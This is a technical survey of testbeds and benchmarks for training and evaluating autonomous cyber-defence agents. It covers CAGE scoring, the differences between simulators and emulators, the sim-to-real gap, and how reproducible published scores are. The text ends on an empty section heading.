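# Open-source testbeds for autonomous cyber defence: what a reproducible benchmark requires

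## What a cyber-defence testbed is and what reproducible means

A cyber-defence testbed is a simulated or emulated computer network in which researchers train software agents to defend the network against attacks and compare the agents' scores. Research on autonomous cyber defence aims to build software that responds to an intrusion without waiting for a human analyst, for example by isolating a machine, deleting a malicious process or restoring a system from a clean copy. Companies already automate part of this work with playbooks, which are fixed scripts that run when a known attack signature appears. A learned defender would instead use experience to choose its responses. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no production defender whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and the evidence that one could work comes almost entirely from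 simulators and small emulated networks. The case for learned defenders therefore depends heavily on testbed scores, and on whether a second group can obtain the same scores.

Researchers have practical reasons not to train these agents on live networks. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) notes that a real network is likely to be too important to its owners to let an agent make mistakes on it. Training also requires attacks, and *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) warns that running them against a production network can seriously disrupt its operations.

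### The agents and what they exchange with the network

In a testbed, the blue agent defends the network and the red agent attacks it. Green agents stand in for ordinary users, who occasionally set off a false alarm as they work. Hicks and colleagues point out that without green agents, a blue agent may learn a defence that works against the attacker but would also cut off ordinary users.

An experiment runs in discrete steps. At each step the blue agent receives an observation, which is the information the testbed gives it about the network, and picks an action, such as inspecting or restoring a machine. It then receives a new observation and a reward, a single number that rates the step. The observation is always partial. One workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of information, so designers summarise the network as a short list of features, in the simplest case one bit per machine showing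 whether an alarm has gone off. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. An episode is one run of the scenario from its starting state to its end, usually after a fixed number of steps.

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts the policy over many episodes to raise the expected discounted sum of future rewards, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The published score is usually the undiscounted sum of the rewards in an episode, averaged over many episodes.

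Some defenders instead follow hand-written rules, and others search ahead through possible futures at each step. More recent defenders use a language model, which can read the observation as text and write its next action without any training on the testbed.

### Testbed, benchmark, simulator, emulator, cyber range

Authors use "testbed" and "benchmark" loosely. In this report, a testbed is the shared platform: the network, the machines, the attackers, the users, and the software that runs and records the experiments. A benchmark is a testbed plus fixed scenarios, rules and a scoring method, so that different agents face the same task. CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is a testbed. CAGE Challenge 2, a competition built on CybORG, is a benchmark because it fixes the network, the attackers and the scoring rule.

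A simulator models a network's behaviour without running the real software. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) defines a simulated action by its preconditions and effects. If the stored state of the network meets the preconditions, the program only updates that state. An emulator runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or containers joined by a virtual network. There the same action becomes a command on a running machine, which may fail for reasons the simulator does not model. A cyber range is an isolated emulated network for exercises and tests, often with human teams on both sides. Simulators are much faster than emulators but less like real networks, and an agent trained in a simulator often performs worse in an emulator. This drop in performance is known as the sim-to-real gap.

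### A few steps of CAGE Challenge 2

CAGE stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. The second CAGE challenge, from 2022, is small enough to follow by hand. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that includes several of the challenge's creators, describes its rules. The network belongs to a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet holds five user machines, User0 to User4. The second holds three enterprise servers and the machine from which the defender works. The third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, on which the factory depends. Firewalls block direct movement from the first subnet to the third, so an attacker has to pass through the enterprise servers.

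The defender sees 52 bits, four for each host, which record signs of scanning, exploitation and attacker access. It has 145 actions. Sleep, which does nothing, and Monitor, which sweeps the whole network for malicious activity, need no target. The other 143 come from 11 types of action that can each be applied to any of the 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host closely. Remove evicts an attacker who has only ordinary user access. Restore returns a host to a clean state and evicts even an attacker with root access (full administrator control). The other eight types each set up a different decoy, a fake service that wastes the attacker's time.

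All rewards are zero or negative, so the defender's task is to lose as little as possible.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker has root access on a user or operational host | 0.1 per host, every step |
| Attacker has root access on an enterprise server or the operational server | 1 per server, every step |
| Defender uses Restore on any host | 1 per use |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 per step |

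Kiely and colleagues write the same rule as R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − b − 10m. Here h and s are the numbers of hosts and servers on which the attacker has root access, b is 1 if the defender has just used Restore, and m is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the attacker starts every episode with root access on User0, which the defender cannot remove.

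B-line is a scripted attacker that starts with a map of the network and heads straight for the operational server. In the first step of an episode, it scans the user subnet for machines, and the defender receives no penalty. In the second, it probes another user machine to learn which services run there. The four bits for that machine change from 0000 to 1000, the pattern for a detected scan. The defender could now place a decoy on the machine, but in this example it waits. In the third step, the attacker exploits a service and, in most cases, gains ordinary user access. The bits then change to 1011 with a probability of about 95 per cent, according to the guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a repaired version of the challenge software. The penalty is still zero, because only root access counts. In the fourth step, the attacker escalates to root, and the defender starts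 to receive a penalty of 0.1 per step.

The published descriptions differ on whether the defender could have stopped this after the third step. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) describes two agents that take turns. According to the Alan Turing Institute guide, both agents choose their actions at the same time, based on the same earlier state, and fixed priorities resolve any conflict. An escalation takes precedence over a Remove, and a Restore takes precedence over an escalation. Under those priorities, a defender that waits for the alarm and then uses Remove, which carries no penalty, is one step too late. It has to use Restore, which carries a penalty of 1, as much as it would lose by leaving the attacker on that user machine for ten steps. A group that rebuilt the challenge from the papers alone could easily get this detail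 wrong and train a different defender.

If nobody interferes, B-line repeats the sequence on two enterprise servers in turn, then on the operational server, and then disrupts the service. From that point the defender loses 13.1 per step: 0.1 for the user machine, 3 for the three servers and 10 for the disruption. The organisers' baseline results, which Wolk and colleagues reprint, agree with this sum. A defender that never acts scores −480.17 against B-line in 50-step episodes and −1134.03 in 100-step episodes, a difference of about 13.1 for each added step. A defender trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scores −30.19 in the same 100-step episodes.

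The competition score is the sum of the average results for each pairing of three attackers with three episode lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps), with 1,000 episodes per pairing. The attackers are B-line; Meander, which has no map and takes over each subnet before moving on; and one that does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone. A perfect score is zero, and the organisers' PPO baseline scored −95.47. The winning team, from Cardiff University, scored −54.57, and Wolk and colleagues, a team from Apple, came second with −57.14.

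### Where the platforms came from

Security researchers were emulating networks long before they wanted to train agents on them. DETERlab, described in 2010, ran real hosts and networks on local hardware, but it was slow to reset, which is a serious drawback when training needs thousands of episodes. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group developed CybORG, which was first described in 2020 and more fully in 2021. Standen and colleagues wanted a platform where an agent could train quickly in a simulator and then run on virtual machines with the same code. They compared eleven alternatives and found none that met all their requirements.

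The CAGE challenges are public contests built on CybORG. A working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, organises them. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Call for Submissions* (2022) gives one aim as packaging the security problem so that AI researchers from outside the field could work on it. The first challenge ran from August 2021 to February 2022 and the second from April to July 2022, both on a small enterprise network. The third ran from September 2022 to February 2023 on a network of drones whose links kept changing. According to Bates and colleagues, the best entries in the third challenge relied on hand-written heuristics.

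The fourth challenge ran from February to May 2024 and is a much larger task. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes five blue agents that share the defence of a segmented military network and can exchange only 8-bit messages. The number of machines and services changes from episode to episode, actions take between one and five time steps, and each episode lasts 500 steps. Green agents run on every host, and most penalties arise when these agents cannot do their work. The second and fourth challenges therefore measure different things, so their scores are not comparable, even if both are −130.

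Other groups built their own platforms over the same years. FARLAND, described in papers in 2021, also pairs a simulator with an emulator, but it focuses on network traffic, whereas CybORG focuses on individual hosts. In 2021 Microsoft released the code of CyberBattleSim, which simulates an attacker spreading through a Windows network after a first break-in. When Standen and colleagues reviewed it that year, it had only a fixed defender and no link to an emulator. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory released Yawning Titan, which reduces a network to an abstract graph, and later the more detailed PrimAITE. NASimEmu, also public, pairs a simulator with an emulator and is used mainly to train attackers that can handle unfamiliar networks. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States published Cyberwheel.

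CAGE remains the most used of these series. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) report in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* that researchers had tried more than 30 methods on its second challenge by late 2024. Deep reinforcement learning still produced the best results, but some defenders already combined a language model with reinforcement-learning agents. Researchers have since tested language models as attackers too. Rice and colleagues list one such evaluation among the 2026 papers that test against the best-known CAGE 4 defenders.

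### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a score

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, distinguishes three ways to get the same result again, and each has a specific meaning for a defence score.

Repeating a result means that the same team gets it again with the same set-up. For a defence score, the team runs its defender again on the same testbed and gets the same average. Even this takes care, because the attacker, the users and often the defender make random choices. A seed is a number that fixes a random generator's output, so that a run comes out the same each time. The evaluation script for KEEP, a well-known CAGE 4 defender, did not seed the defender's own choices. In a two-episode test by Rice and colleagues, the original script returned −154. With the missing seed added, it returned −194 on two different machines, matching to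 the last printed digit.

Reproducing a result means that a different team obtains it with the same set-up. For computational work, ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) specifies that the second team uses the first team's artifacts (the released code, data and trained models). The results must also match "with stated precision", so a single number is not enough. KEEP's published score of −193.68 meets this definition. Rice and colleagues ran the released model and got −191.34, with a 95 per cent interval from −202.61 to −180.07, which contains the published score.

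That result applies to the trained defender and doesn't show whether the training procedure would produce another one as good. The same group repaired two faults in the training code and trained KEEP again from scratch, in three runs with different seeds. The final scores were between −316.72 and −189.97, and only one fell inside the interval. Anyone who claims that a defence score is reproducible should therefore state whether the second team reran the finished agent or trained a new one.

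A result is replicated when a different team obtains it with a set-up it has built completely independently. For a testbed, that team would write its own version of the network, attackers and rules from the published description, train its own defender, and get the same score within the stated precision. The Alan Turing Institute has partly done this with MiniCAGE, a simplified and much faster reimplementation of CAGE Challenge 2, although its developers knew the original code well and had repaired it themselves.

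ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match usage in other sciences. On badges issued up to 14 May of that year, "reproduced" means what ACM now calls "replicated", and vice versa.

The difference between rerunning the original code and writing a new version from the rules matters because rerunning the code repeats its faults. In the first release of CAGE Challenge 2, the Remove action reported success whether or not it had worked. Any team that reran that code got the same false reports, and could have matched the published scores without noticing. A team that wrote its own version from the rules might have found the error.

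## Choosing between a simulated and an emulated network

Testbed builders have to decide early whether agents will act in a simulator or an emulator. Hicks and colleagues recommend first writing down the defence problem that the testbed is for. Their guidance comes from an online workshop in November 2025 with 25 experts from universities, companies and government. Participants answered set questions and discussed their answers in three sessions, and the organisers later sorted the material by theme. The guidance is therefore expert opinion rather than an experimental result. Because the workshop kept contributions anonymous, readers cannot tell how many participants supported each recommendation.

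### Specifying the problem

The specification should cover the layout and size of the network, the services its owner needs to keep running, the assets to protect, the attacker's goals and techniques, and what the defender can and cannot do. It should also state what is uncertain, such as how much the real network may change, because agents will have to cope with that variation.

A Swedish evaluation gives a concrete example. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, defend a network of 37 machines that tracks maintenance, orders spare parts and stores salaries. The defender can shut a machine down or block its traffic with other parts of the network. An episode lasts two hours, roughly the time the automated attacker needs to reach its goals when nobody interferes. An outside party rated each type of machine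 from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The ratings define the cost of each step:

cost = sum of (C + I) over machines the attacker controls + sum of A over machines the defender has shut down

The defender loses half of a machine's availability rating for each step its traffic is blocked. An office computer is rated 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability, so the defender loses 7 points per step if the attacker controls it, 5 if it is shut down and 2.5 if its traffic is blocked. Shutting it down just before the attacker takes it reduces the loss by 2 points per step, but shutting it down when it was never in danger adds a loss of 5 points per step.

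Hicks and colleagues then advise reducing the specification to a minimum viable problem, the smallest version that keeps the same kind of decision and the same causes and effects. Designers can use fewer machines, smaller observations and fewer actions, and can start with an attacker that never changes its strategy. A minimum version of the Swedish problem might have five machines, one scripted attacker and one user whose work sets off false alarms. It would still need the penalty for lost availability. Otherwise, the best defence would be to shut everything down at once. Designers add realism back in stages once agents can solve the small version.

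### Two parts of the sim-to-real gap

Hicks and colleagues split the sim-to-real gap into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the virtual network and the real one, including differences in machines, software, and the behaviour of users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when designers turn network defence into a reinforcement-learning task. They must compress the network's state into an observation, define a list of actions, divide continuous activity into steps, and express the defence's aims as a single number.

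Moving from a simulator to an emulator mainly narrows the virtualisation gap, mostly by making the machines and software more realistic. The users can follow the same crude script in either. An agent trained on a live network, with real users and attackers, would have no virtualisation gap, but it could still fail because its observation left out a log that any analyst would check. The two gaps are connected, because a simulator that produces no logs cannot supply an observation built from them. A choice made for speed can therefore limit what the defender sees.

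### What speaks for each option

The main argument for a simulator is that reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), in *NASimEmu*, trained agents for about 41 million steps in roughly 20 hours on two processor cores. The Swedish range allows one decision every 30 seconds. Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents for 2 million steps in a simulator, which would have taken about 694 days on a single copy of the range. They found a handful of earlier groups that had trained defenders directly on emulated networks, all of which had fewer than ten machines.

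The main risk of a simulator is that an agent may learn from its artefacts, regularities in the program that do not exist in a real network. Such an agent can score very well in training and then behave unpredictably elsewhere. Hicks and colleagues therefore prefer virtual machines or containers running real software where the project has the resources. They accept a very abstract simulator for a simple problem, provided its designers check it against something more realistic. They are wary of custom simulators of moderate detail, which can be complicated to build and still fail to match the real network.

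A third option is to pair a simulator with an emulator that shares its interface. The agent trains in the simulator, and a translation layer then turns its actions into commands on real machines and turns the resulting logs back into observations. CybORG's designers planned such a pair, but Janisch and colleagues report that the designers never published the emulator and confirmed by email that they had stopped developing it. Public CAGE scores therefore come from the simulator.

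Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Cyberwheel grew out of an attempt to extend the CAGE 2 version of CybORG. Its developers objected to CybORG's fixed network layout, weak attackers and lack of an emulator, among other things. Cyberwheel uses the same definitions of the network, attacker behaviour, actions, observations and rewards for both simulation and emulation. Hicks and colleagues cite it as good practice because its observations imitate the output of real detection tools. The shared configuration makes a transfer test easier to run, but the first published results do not include one. Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, trained an agent to place decoys, but only in simulation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that Cyberwheel's reported results still depend on particular scenarios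 and on assumptions about the detectors.

A shared interface also leaves developers with two systems to keep consistent. CyGIL, a Canadian platform, reduces that work by generating its simulator automatically. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) report in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* that agents trained in the generated simulator transferred fully to the emulator.

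### How fast simulators run

Simulators differ greatly in speed. The original CAGE 2 code contains structure meant for a future emulator, which slows training. MiniCAGE, the Alan Turing Institute's reimplementation, drops that structure and runs many copies of the network in parallel. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) compares the two versions using random actions and reports speed-ups of about 15, 65, 950 and 800 times for four sizes of run. The 950-fold speed-up came from 100 parallel runs on a single processor. A team whose training method uses only one copy of the network at a time can expect a much smaller gain.

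NetForge RL, a simulator with one attacker and three cooperating defenders, reaches higher speeds in a version that leaves more out. Jankowski (2026) reports 250,000 steps a second for 4,096 copies of this reduced version running on a laptop processor, compared with about 144 for the full version. A single copy of the reduced version runs at about 300 steps a second, only twice as fast as the full version, so nearly all of the gain comes from running copies together.

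The full version writes Windows event logs and converts their text into numbers for the defenders, whereas the reduced version gives them one alert value per machine. Jankowski therefore does not present the figures as a speed-up, and warns that policies do not transfer between the versions. The reduced version is for debugging training code and estimating how much computing a project will need. Jankowski also counts environment steps and agent steps separately. With four agents, the same run amounts to a million agent steps a second, so anyone comparing published speeds has to check which kind of step the developers counted.

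### Checking a fast version against a slow one

A fast simulator is useful only if its results hold in the slower system it replaces. Emerson and colleagues tested MiniCAGE with six pairs of agents, combining three defenders (one that restores machines, one that places decoys and one that does nothing) with the two scripted attackers B-line and Meander. Each pair played 500 episodes of 100 steps in both MiniCAGE and the slower simulator. The correlation between the two sets of rewards was 1.00, and every average fell within the standard error of its counterpart.

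This is good evidence that the same scripted agents receive similar penalties in both programs. For several reasons, it is weaker evidence that a learning agent would face the same problem in each.

A correlation over six pairs depends mostly on the largest differences between them. In CAGE 2, a defender that does nothing can lose over a thousand points, while the top two entries were only a few points apart. The simulators could therefore rank two good defenders in opposite orders while their scores still had a correlation that rounds to 1.00. Comparing the averages is a better check, but it also covers only these six pairs.

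Two simulators can also produce the same totals even when their individual steps differ. If one detects attacks slightly too often and also lets them spread slightly too fast, the two errors may cancel out. A stricter test starts both simulators from the same state, gives them the same actions and random draws, and compares their states after every step. Jankowski uses this kind of test to check the reduced version of NetForge RL against a reference implementation.

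Moreover, scripted defenders take only the actions their rules call for. Three fixed defenders leave many combinations of states and actions untried, although Emerson and colleagues argue that the six pairs together explore all the states and actions. A learning agent tries many more combinations, and training rewards it for finding any state in which the simulator makes defence too easy.

Rewards do not show what the defender sees or which actions it has. MiniCAGE adds information about earlier scans and decoys to the observation. It also replaces the separate decoy actions with one per machine, which automatically places the strongest decoy available. These changes make training easier, but a policy trained in MiniCAGE would need some translation before it could be used in the original challenge. Hicks and colleagues recommend comparing observations, the actions possible in each state and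 the resulting changes of state, as well as rewards. They also recommend making the comparison with real software. MiniCAGE's test compares one simulator with another, so it would not detect any unrealistic feature that both share.

### Moving trained agents

Agents can perform much worse even when moved from one simulator to another. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained an attacking agent that won 99.1 per cent of its episodes in Cyberwheel but only 47.4 per cent in NetSecGame, another simulator, although the researchers had translated the observations and actions of both into a common form. No real software was involved, so the loss must come from differences between the two simulators. A second agent, trained with an extra step to make the two simulators' observations look alike, won 60.5 per cent in Cyberwheel and 45.2 per cent in NetSecGame. The gap was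 much smaller only because the agent did worse in Cyberwheel. Transfer results should therefore include both scores, not just the difference.

In the NASimEmu test, Janisch and colleagues moved an attacking agent from a simulator to an emulated network of ten virtual hosts running real software on one ordinary computer. The network used a layout the agent had seen in training. They followed a single run for 17 steps, until the agent reached a machine with sensitive data. Unlike in the simulator, connections were sometimes unreliable and some actions failed for no obvious reason. The agent recovered by repeating the failed action, because a failure left its observation unchanged and the same observation usually led to the same choice.

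The run shows that the translation between simulator and emulator works. It gives no success rate, and it doesn't test a defender, since NASimEmu has none. The simulator also makes several simplifications that one run could not test. For example, an attack on a service always works if the service is present, and a firewall either blocks or allows all traffic between two subnets.

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded until March 2025, tried to transfer defensive agents from a simulator to a cyber range. It trained the agents in PrimAITE, which simulates connections, traffic, operating systems and services, then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a range hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that led the agents' development, says in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) that software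 wrappers let an agent run in both "with minimal additional effort".

The defence company QinetiQ evaluated the agents independently of the teams that trained them. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) describes a model of a military communication network with two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives. The evaluators measured how well the users could carry out their missions with no attack or defence, under attack, and after the defender had tried to recover the network. They also ran the defender with no attack to see whether the defender itself caused harm. They found that the two environments were configured differently, and concluded that more varied training could make agents more robust.

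QinetiQ's account contains no scores, so other groups cannot tell how much performance the agent lost. Hicks and colleagues cite a later conference paper that reports some success but also a significant engineering challenge. This is consistent with the newsletter, because a wrapper lets an agent run in a second environment, but developers still have to make the agent's observations and actions mean the same thing there.

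### The evaluation in Sweden's CRATE range

Nyberg and colleagues published the most detailed numbers for defenders that moved from a simulator to real software. They used reinforcement learning to train two agents in a simulator that represents an attack as a path through a graph of possible steps, some of which the defender can block. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), by the same group, describes this simulator. The agents receive the network as a database of facts, so they can handle added or removed machines without retraining. One agent trained on perfect alerts. The other trained on alerts with a 1 per cent false positive rate and a 1 per cent false negative rate for each attack step.

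The researchers then tested both agents on the 37-machine network in CRATE, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They added a rule-based defender, which responds to every alert, and one that does nothing. An automated tool attacked the network in two configurations. "Guided" attacks only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server, while "Exploratory" chooses targets more randomly and has more actions. Some episodes included simulated users who sent email, opened files and logged in to other machines. The team ran 134 two-hour episodes, about 30 for each type of defender. Five people with experience of log analysis also did the task, three against Guided and two against Exploratory.

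The table gives the average score for each defender, where a score closer to zero is better.

| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | −11,020 | −10,875 |
| Rule-based | −4,721 | −9,525 | −11,586 | −12,157 |
| Trained without noise | −6,307 | −13,205 | −12,422 | −14,270 |
| Trained with noise | −3,214 | −5,812 | −7,779 | −8,597 |
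| Human operators | – | −2,956 | – | −2,875 |

Nyberg and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can beat a hand-written rule. The agent trained with noise did so in all four conditions, while the agent trained without noise lost to the rule in all four. Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender and scored about the same as the human operators. Against the Exploratory attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender except the noise-trained agent, and the human operators scored far better than any agent. Only two or three people faced each attacker, so the human averages are rough.

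The automated defenders did stop attacks. Against Guided with users present, the noise-trained agent reduced the attack's damage from 2,883 to 1,655. But it also caused 4,157 in lost availability, mostly by responding to false alerts. These mistakes are serious because the defender has no action that turns a machine back on. An episode has about 240 steps, so wrongly shutting down three office computers at the start causes a loss of 3,600, more than Guided causes on an undefended network.

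The simulator and the range also differed most clearly in their false alerts. In the simulator, each attack step led directly to a matching observation, apart from any noise added in training. In the range, the defender saw only what hand-written rules matched to attack steps in the monitoring software's logs. With no attacker present, these rules raised a false alert 1.7 per cent of the time for each attack step, and 3.3 per cent once the simulated users were at work. The noise-trained agent had encountered a false-alert rate of only 1 per cent in training, yet it was more cautious than the other agent, waiting 94 per cent of the time instead of 85 per cent. This small change to the simulator's observations greatly improved performance on real software.

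Other differences came from mistakes. The machine where the attacker started should have run the monitoring software but did not, and nobody noticed until the evaluation was over. As a result, the defender could never fully block the attacker, although it could in the simulator. A fault also kept one type of alert from reaching the agents. Some shutdown commands failed because a message queue was full, but the agents' records showed them as successful. Because all these differences were present at once, the scores cannot show how much each one reduced performance. *ARENA* (2026) proposes an experiment that could, by keeping the attack campaign fixed, changing the environment and the meaning of the observations, and recording which change accounts for any loss.

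Early on, the attack tool stopped working properly for several rounds, and the researchers at first credited their defenders with blocking it. They found the fault only when the defender that does nothing scored very well. After that, they began each day by running the attacker against no defence to confirm that its attacks still succeeded.

Nyberg and colleagues have released the simulator, its training scenarios, the software that translates the logs, and the data from the evaluation. They cannot share the emulated network or the attack tool. Another group can therefore repeat the training and reanalyse the logs, but it cannot run a new agent under the same conditions.

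## Building the target machines, the network and its users

To rerun an experiment on an emulated network, a second group needs the same machines, connected in the same way and in the same starting state. Developers who want others to reuse a testbed publish instructions that a computer can follow to build these machines, rather than copies of the virtual machines, because copies are large, may contain commercial software that the developers have no right to pass on, and do not show how the machines were configured.

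### Building, resetting and checking the machines

SOCBED, a testbed from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, follows this approach. Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues designed it to produce log data for intrusion detection research, and described it in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021). It represents a small company with Windows clients, Linux servers and a router, plus an attacker outside the company. Scripts automatically download the operating systems, create the virtual machines, and install and configure the software. They use a fixed version of every component, because a newer version could write different logs or remove the vulnerability that an attack relies on.

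The scripts then save a snapshot of each machine, a copy of its exact state. Every episode starts from these snapshots. Otherwise, a backdoor or firewall rule from one episode would still be there in the next.

Configuration files can describe the rest of the experiment. *NetSecBed* (Bitzki, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) presents a container-based testbed with 60 attack scenarios. Each scenario has one file with instructions for building the container and another, in the plain-text format YAML, with the scenario's name, settings and safety notes. The program that runs the experiments reads these files, so researchers can add a scenario without changing the program.

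A machine can start up while the services on it are broken, so a testbed also needs health checks. SOCBED's tests start the whole network and check the machines' set-up, the attacks, the logging and the clocks. Checks like these could have found the missing monitoring software in Sweden's CRATE range before the evaluation began.

NetSecBed keeps checking the service during the experiment by sending it test requests throughout each run's warm-up, attack and cool-down. In one demonstration, an attacker flooded a web server with connection requests for ten seconds. During the warm-up, the server answered every test request, typically in 3 milliseconds. During the attack, it answered only 55.6 per cent, and the median response time rose to 1,276 milliseconds. During the cool-down, it again answered every test request. The warm-up figures let a reader rule out that the server was already failing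 before the attack.

### How closely two builds agree

Uetz and colleagues built SOCBED from scratch on two laptops and ran the same nine-step scripted attack 20 times on each. Half of the runs used Windows' default logging and half used a more detailed configuration. Detection tools raised an alert for four of the nine steps in every run with default logging, and for six in every run with detailed logging. The main result was the same on both laptops.

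The logs were not identical. Two attack steps set off slightly different numbers of alerts from run to run. In additional runs, the average numbers of two types of alert also differed between the laptops (p < 0.003 for each), probably because the network monitor missed packets at different rates. Windows' background activity varied too, even though every run started from the same snapshot.

A seeded simulator can repeat a score exactly, as KEEP's evaluation did, but an emulator running real operating systems cannot, so its scoring has to tolerate small differences in the logs. Across all SOCBED runs with the same logging configuration, a score based on whether the defender detected each attack step would have been the same, but one based on the number of alerts would have varied.

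### Containers or virtual machines

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. A container is an isolated group of programs that shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. Sharing the kernel causes most of the practical differences between the two.

| | Containers | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Start quickly and need little memory | Need memory and disk space for a full operating system each |
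| Realism | Run real services, but share one kernel | Run a complete system with its own kernel and system logs |
| Windows | Unavailable on a Linux host | Available, but demanding to run |
| Licensing | Mostly free Linux software, which is easy to share | Windows and commercial network devices need licences |

Uetz and colleagues chose virtual machines because containers would not have let them attack the kernel or collect its logs. For a small network, SOCBED needs only a computer with 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk space. The team also ran a version with more than a hundred systems, but that required dedicated hardware and a commercial product to manage the virtual machines.

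At the simpler end, David and Gervais (2026) built 20 vulnerable services in containers for *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, which compares ways of organising language-model agents that search for security flaws. Ten targets are web services written in Python and ten are network programs written in C. Each has between 15 and 44 lines of code and one main vulnerability, and resets to the same state before use.

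Machine-readable descriptions list each target's address, vulnerability and source folder. Scripts check that these descriptions agree with the configuration file that starts the containers. They also check that there are exactly 20 targets, each with a different type of vulnerability, and that the experiment plan contains all 600 runs (five team structures, three models, 20 targets and two levels of access). These checks guard against the easy mistake of changing a target but not its documentation.

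Such control is useful for comparing levels of access. The running service was the same in every run, but in half of them agents could also read, though not alter, its source code. They found and confirmed the vulnerability in 67.0 per cent of runs with the code and 32.7 per cent without it. Because nothing else about the target changed, the difference must come from access to the code. All 600 runs took about 12.7 hours on one Apple computer and cost $40.88 in model fees.

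The small targets also limit what the results can show. An agent can quickly read an entire 20-line program, but it can't do that with most real applications. David and Gervais tested two targets with more than 10,000 lines each, but kept them out of the main results. Each target also stands alone, with no wider network to defend or ordinary users to protect.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It emulates a small, a medium and a large company network in GNS3, a program for building virtual networks. The small network has one firewall and one switch. The large one has five core routers and four floors, each with its own router, firewall and main switch. The firewalls and routers run real Fortinet and Cisco software, while the computers on the network are Linux containers. GNS3 can also run Windows, but the team left it out because it needs much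 more computing power.

In one experiment, language-model agents studied an attack and wrote commands to block it. The testbed then replayed the attack and checked whether the compromised machine could still reach another local machine and fetch a web page. It restored the network from a snapshot before the next attempt. Changes to the computers, such as tighter file permissions, succeeded in 63.3 per cent of 341 attempts. Traffic-filtering rules on network devices succeeded in only 5.8 per cent of 139 attempts. The agents often wrote valid rules but put them on the wrong device, or placed them after a rule that already allowed the traffic. A simulator in which every "block" action succeeds would not have revealed these mistakes.

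The experiment's check could miss serious disruption, because a machine that can fetch one web page may still have lost access to its email or file server. Frydman and colleagues also treat the replayed attack as deterministic and attribute all variation between repeats to the language model. Given SOCBED's results, this assumption is worth testing by replaying the attack several times with no defence in place.

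The team has released the network layouts, device configurations, containers, attack scripts and logs, but not the agents' code or the code that operates GNS3. Another group could rebuild the networks if it had the commercial device software, but would have to write its own automation.

### The Thales gym, layer by layer

In October 2026, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues at the defence company Thales published *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*. Their design, which they describe as a series of separate layers, includes simulated users and automatic labelling of traffic.

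The lowest layer is Kathará, a tool that reads configuration files, starts a Docker container for each machine, and connects the containers into a network. Everything runs in a virtualised environment, so several copies can run at the same time without interfering with one another.

The network has two internal subnets and an outside network. The outer subnet contains five users' machines and two that the attacker already controls. The inner subnet contains the internal websites, a file server and a DNS server, which translates domain names into numerical addresses. The outside network stands in for the internet, with two public websites, an internet provider and the attacker's control server. Firewalls stop outside traffic from reaching the inner subnet.

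A program called Droids simulates the users, following instructions in YAML files. Its simplest jobs perform a single action, such as opening a web page or a file. A second type adds random choices and delays, and a third runs other jobs in sequence or at the same time. The attacker is built from the same types of job, so its timing can resemble a user's. In the published scenario, the attacker breaks into an internal web server, gathers files, sends them out of the network and deletes its traces.

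The capture layer extracts measurements from the traffic immediately, for live displays and eventually for defending agents. It also saves the raw packets, so researchers can later extract different measurements without repeating the run. The software uses markers in the web requests to identify which packets belong to the attack. It then gives each flow (the packets of one connection) the most serious label found among its packets. Anyone copying this method should make the markers equally long in harmless and malicious requests, because otherwise a classifier could learn to recognise attacks by the extra bytes.

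Finally, a management layer starts and stops the network and gives access to individual machines. Hürten and colleagues plan for future defending agents to act through this layer, but their experiment tests only a classifier that detects attacks.

### What happened when the traffic changed

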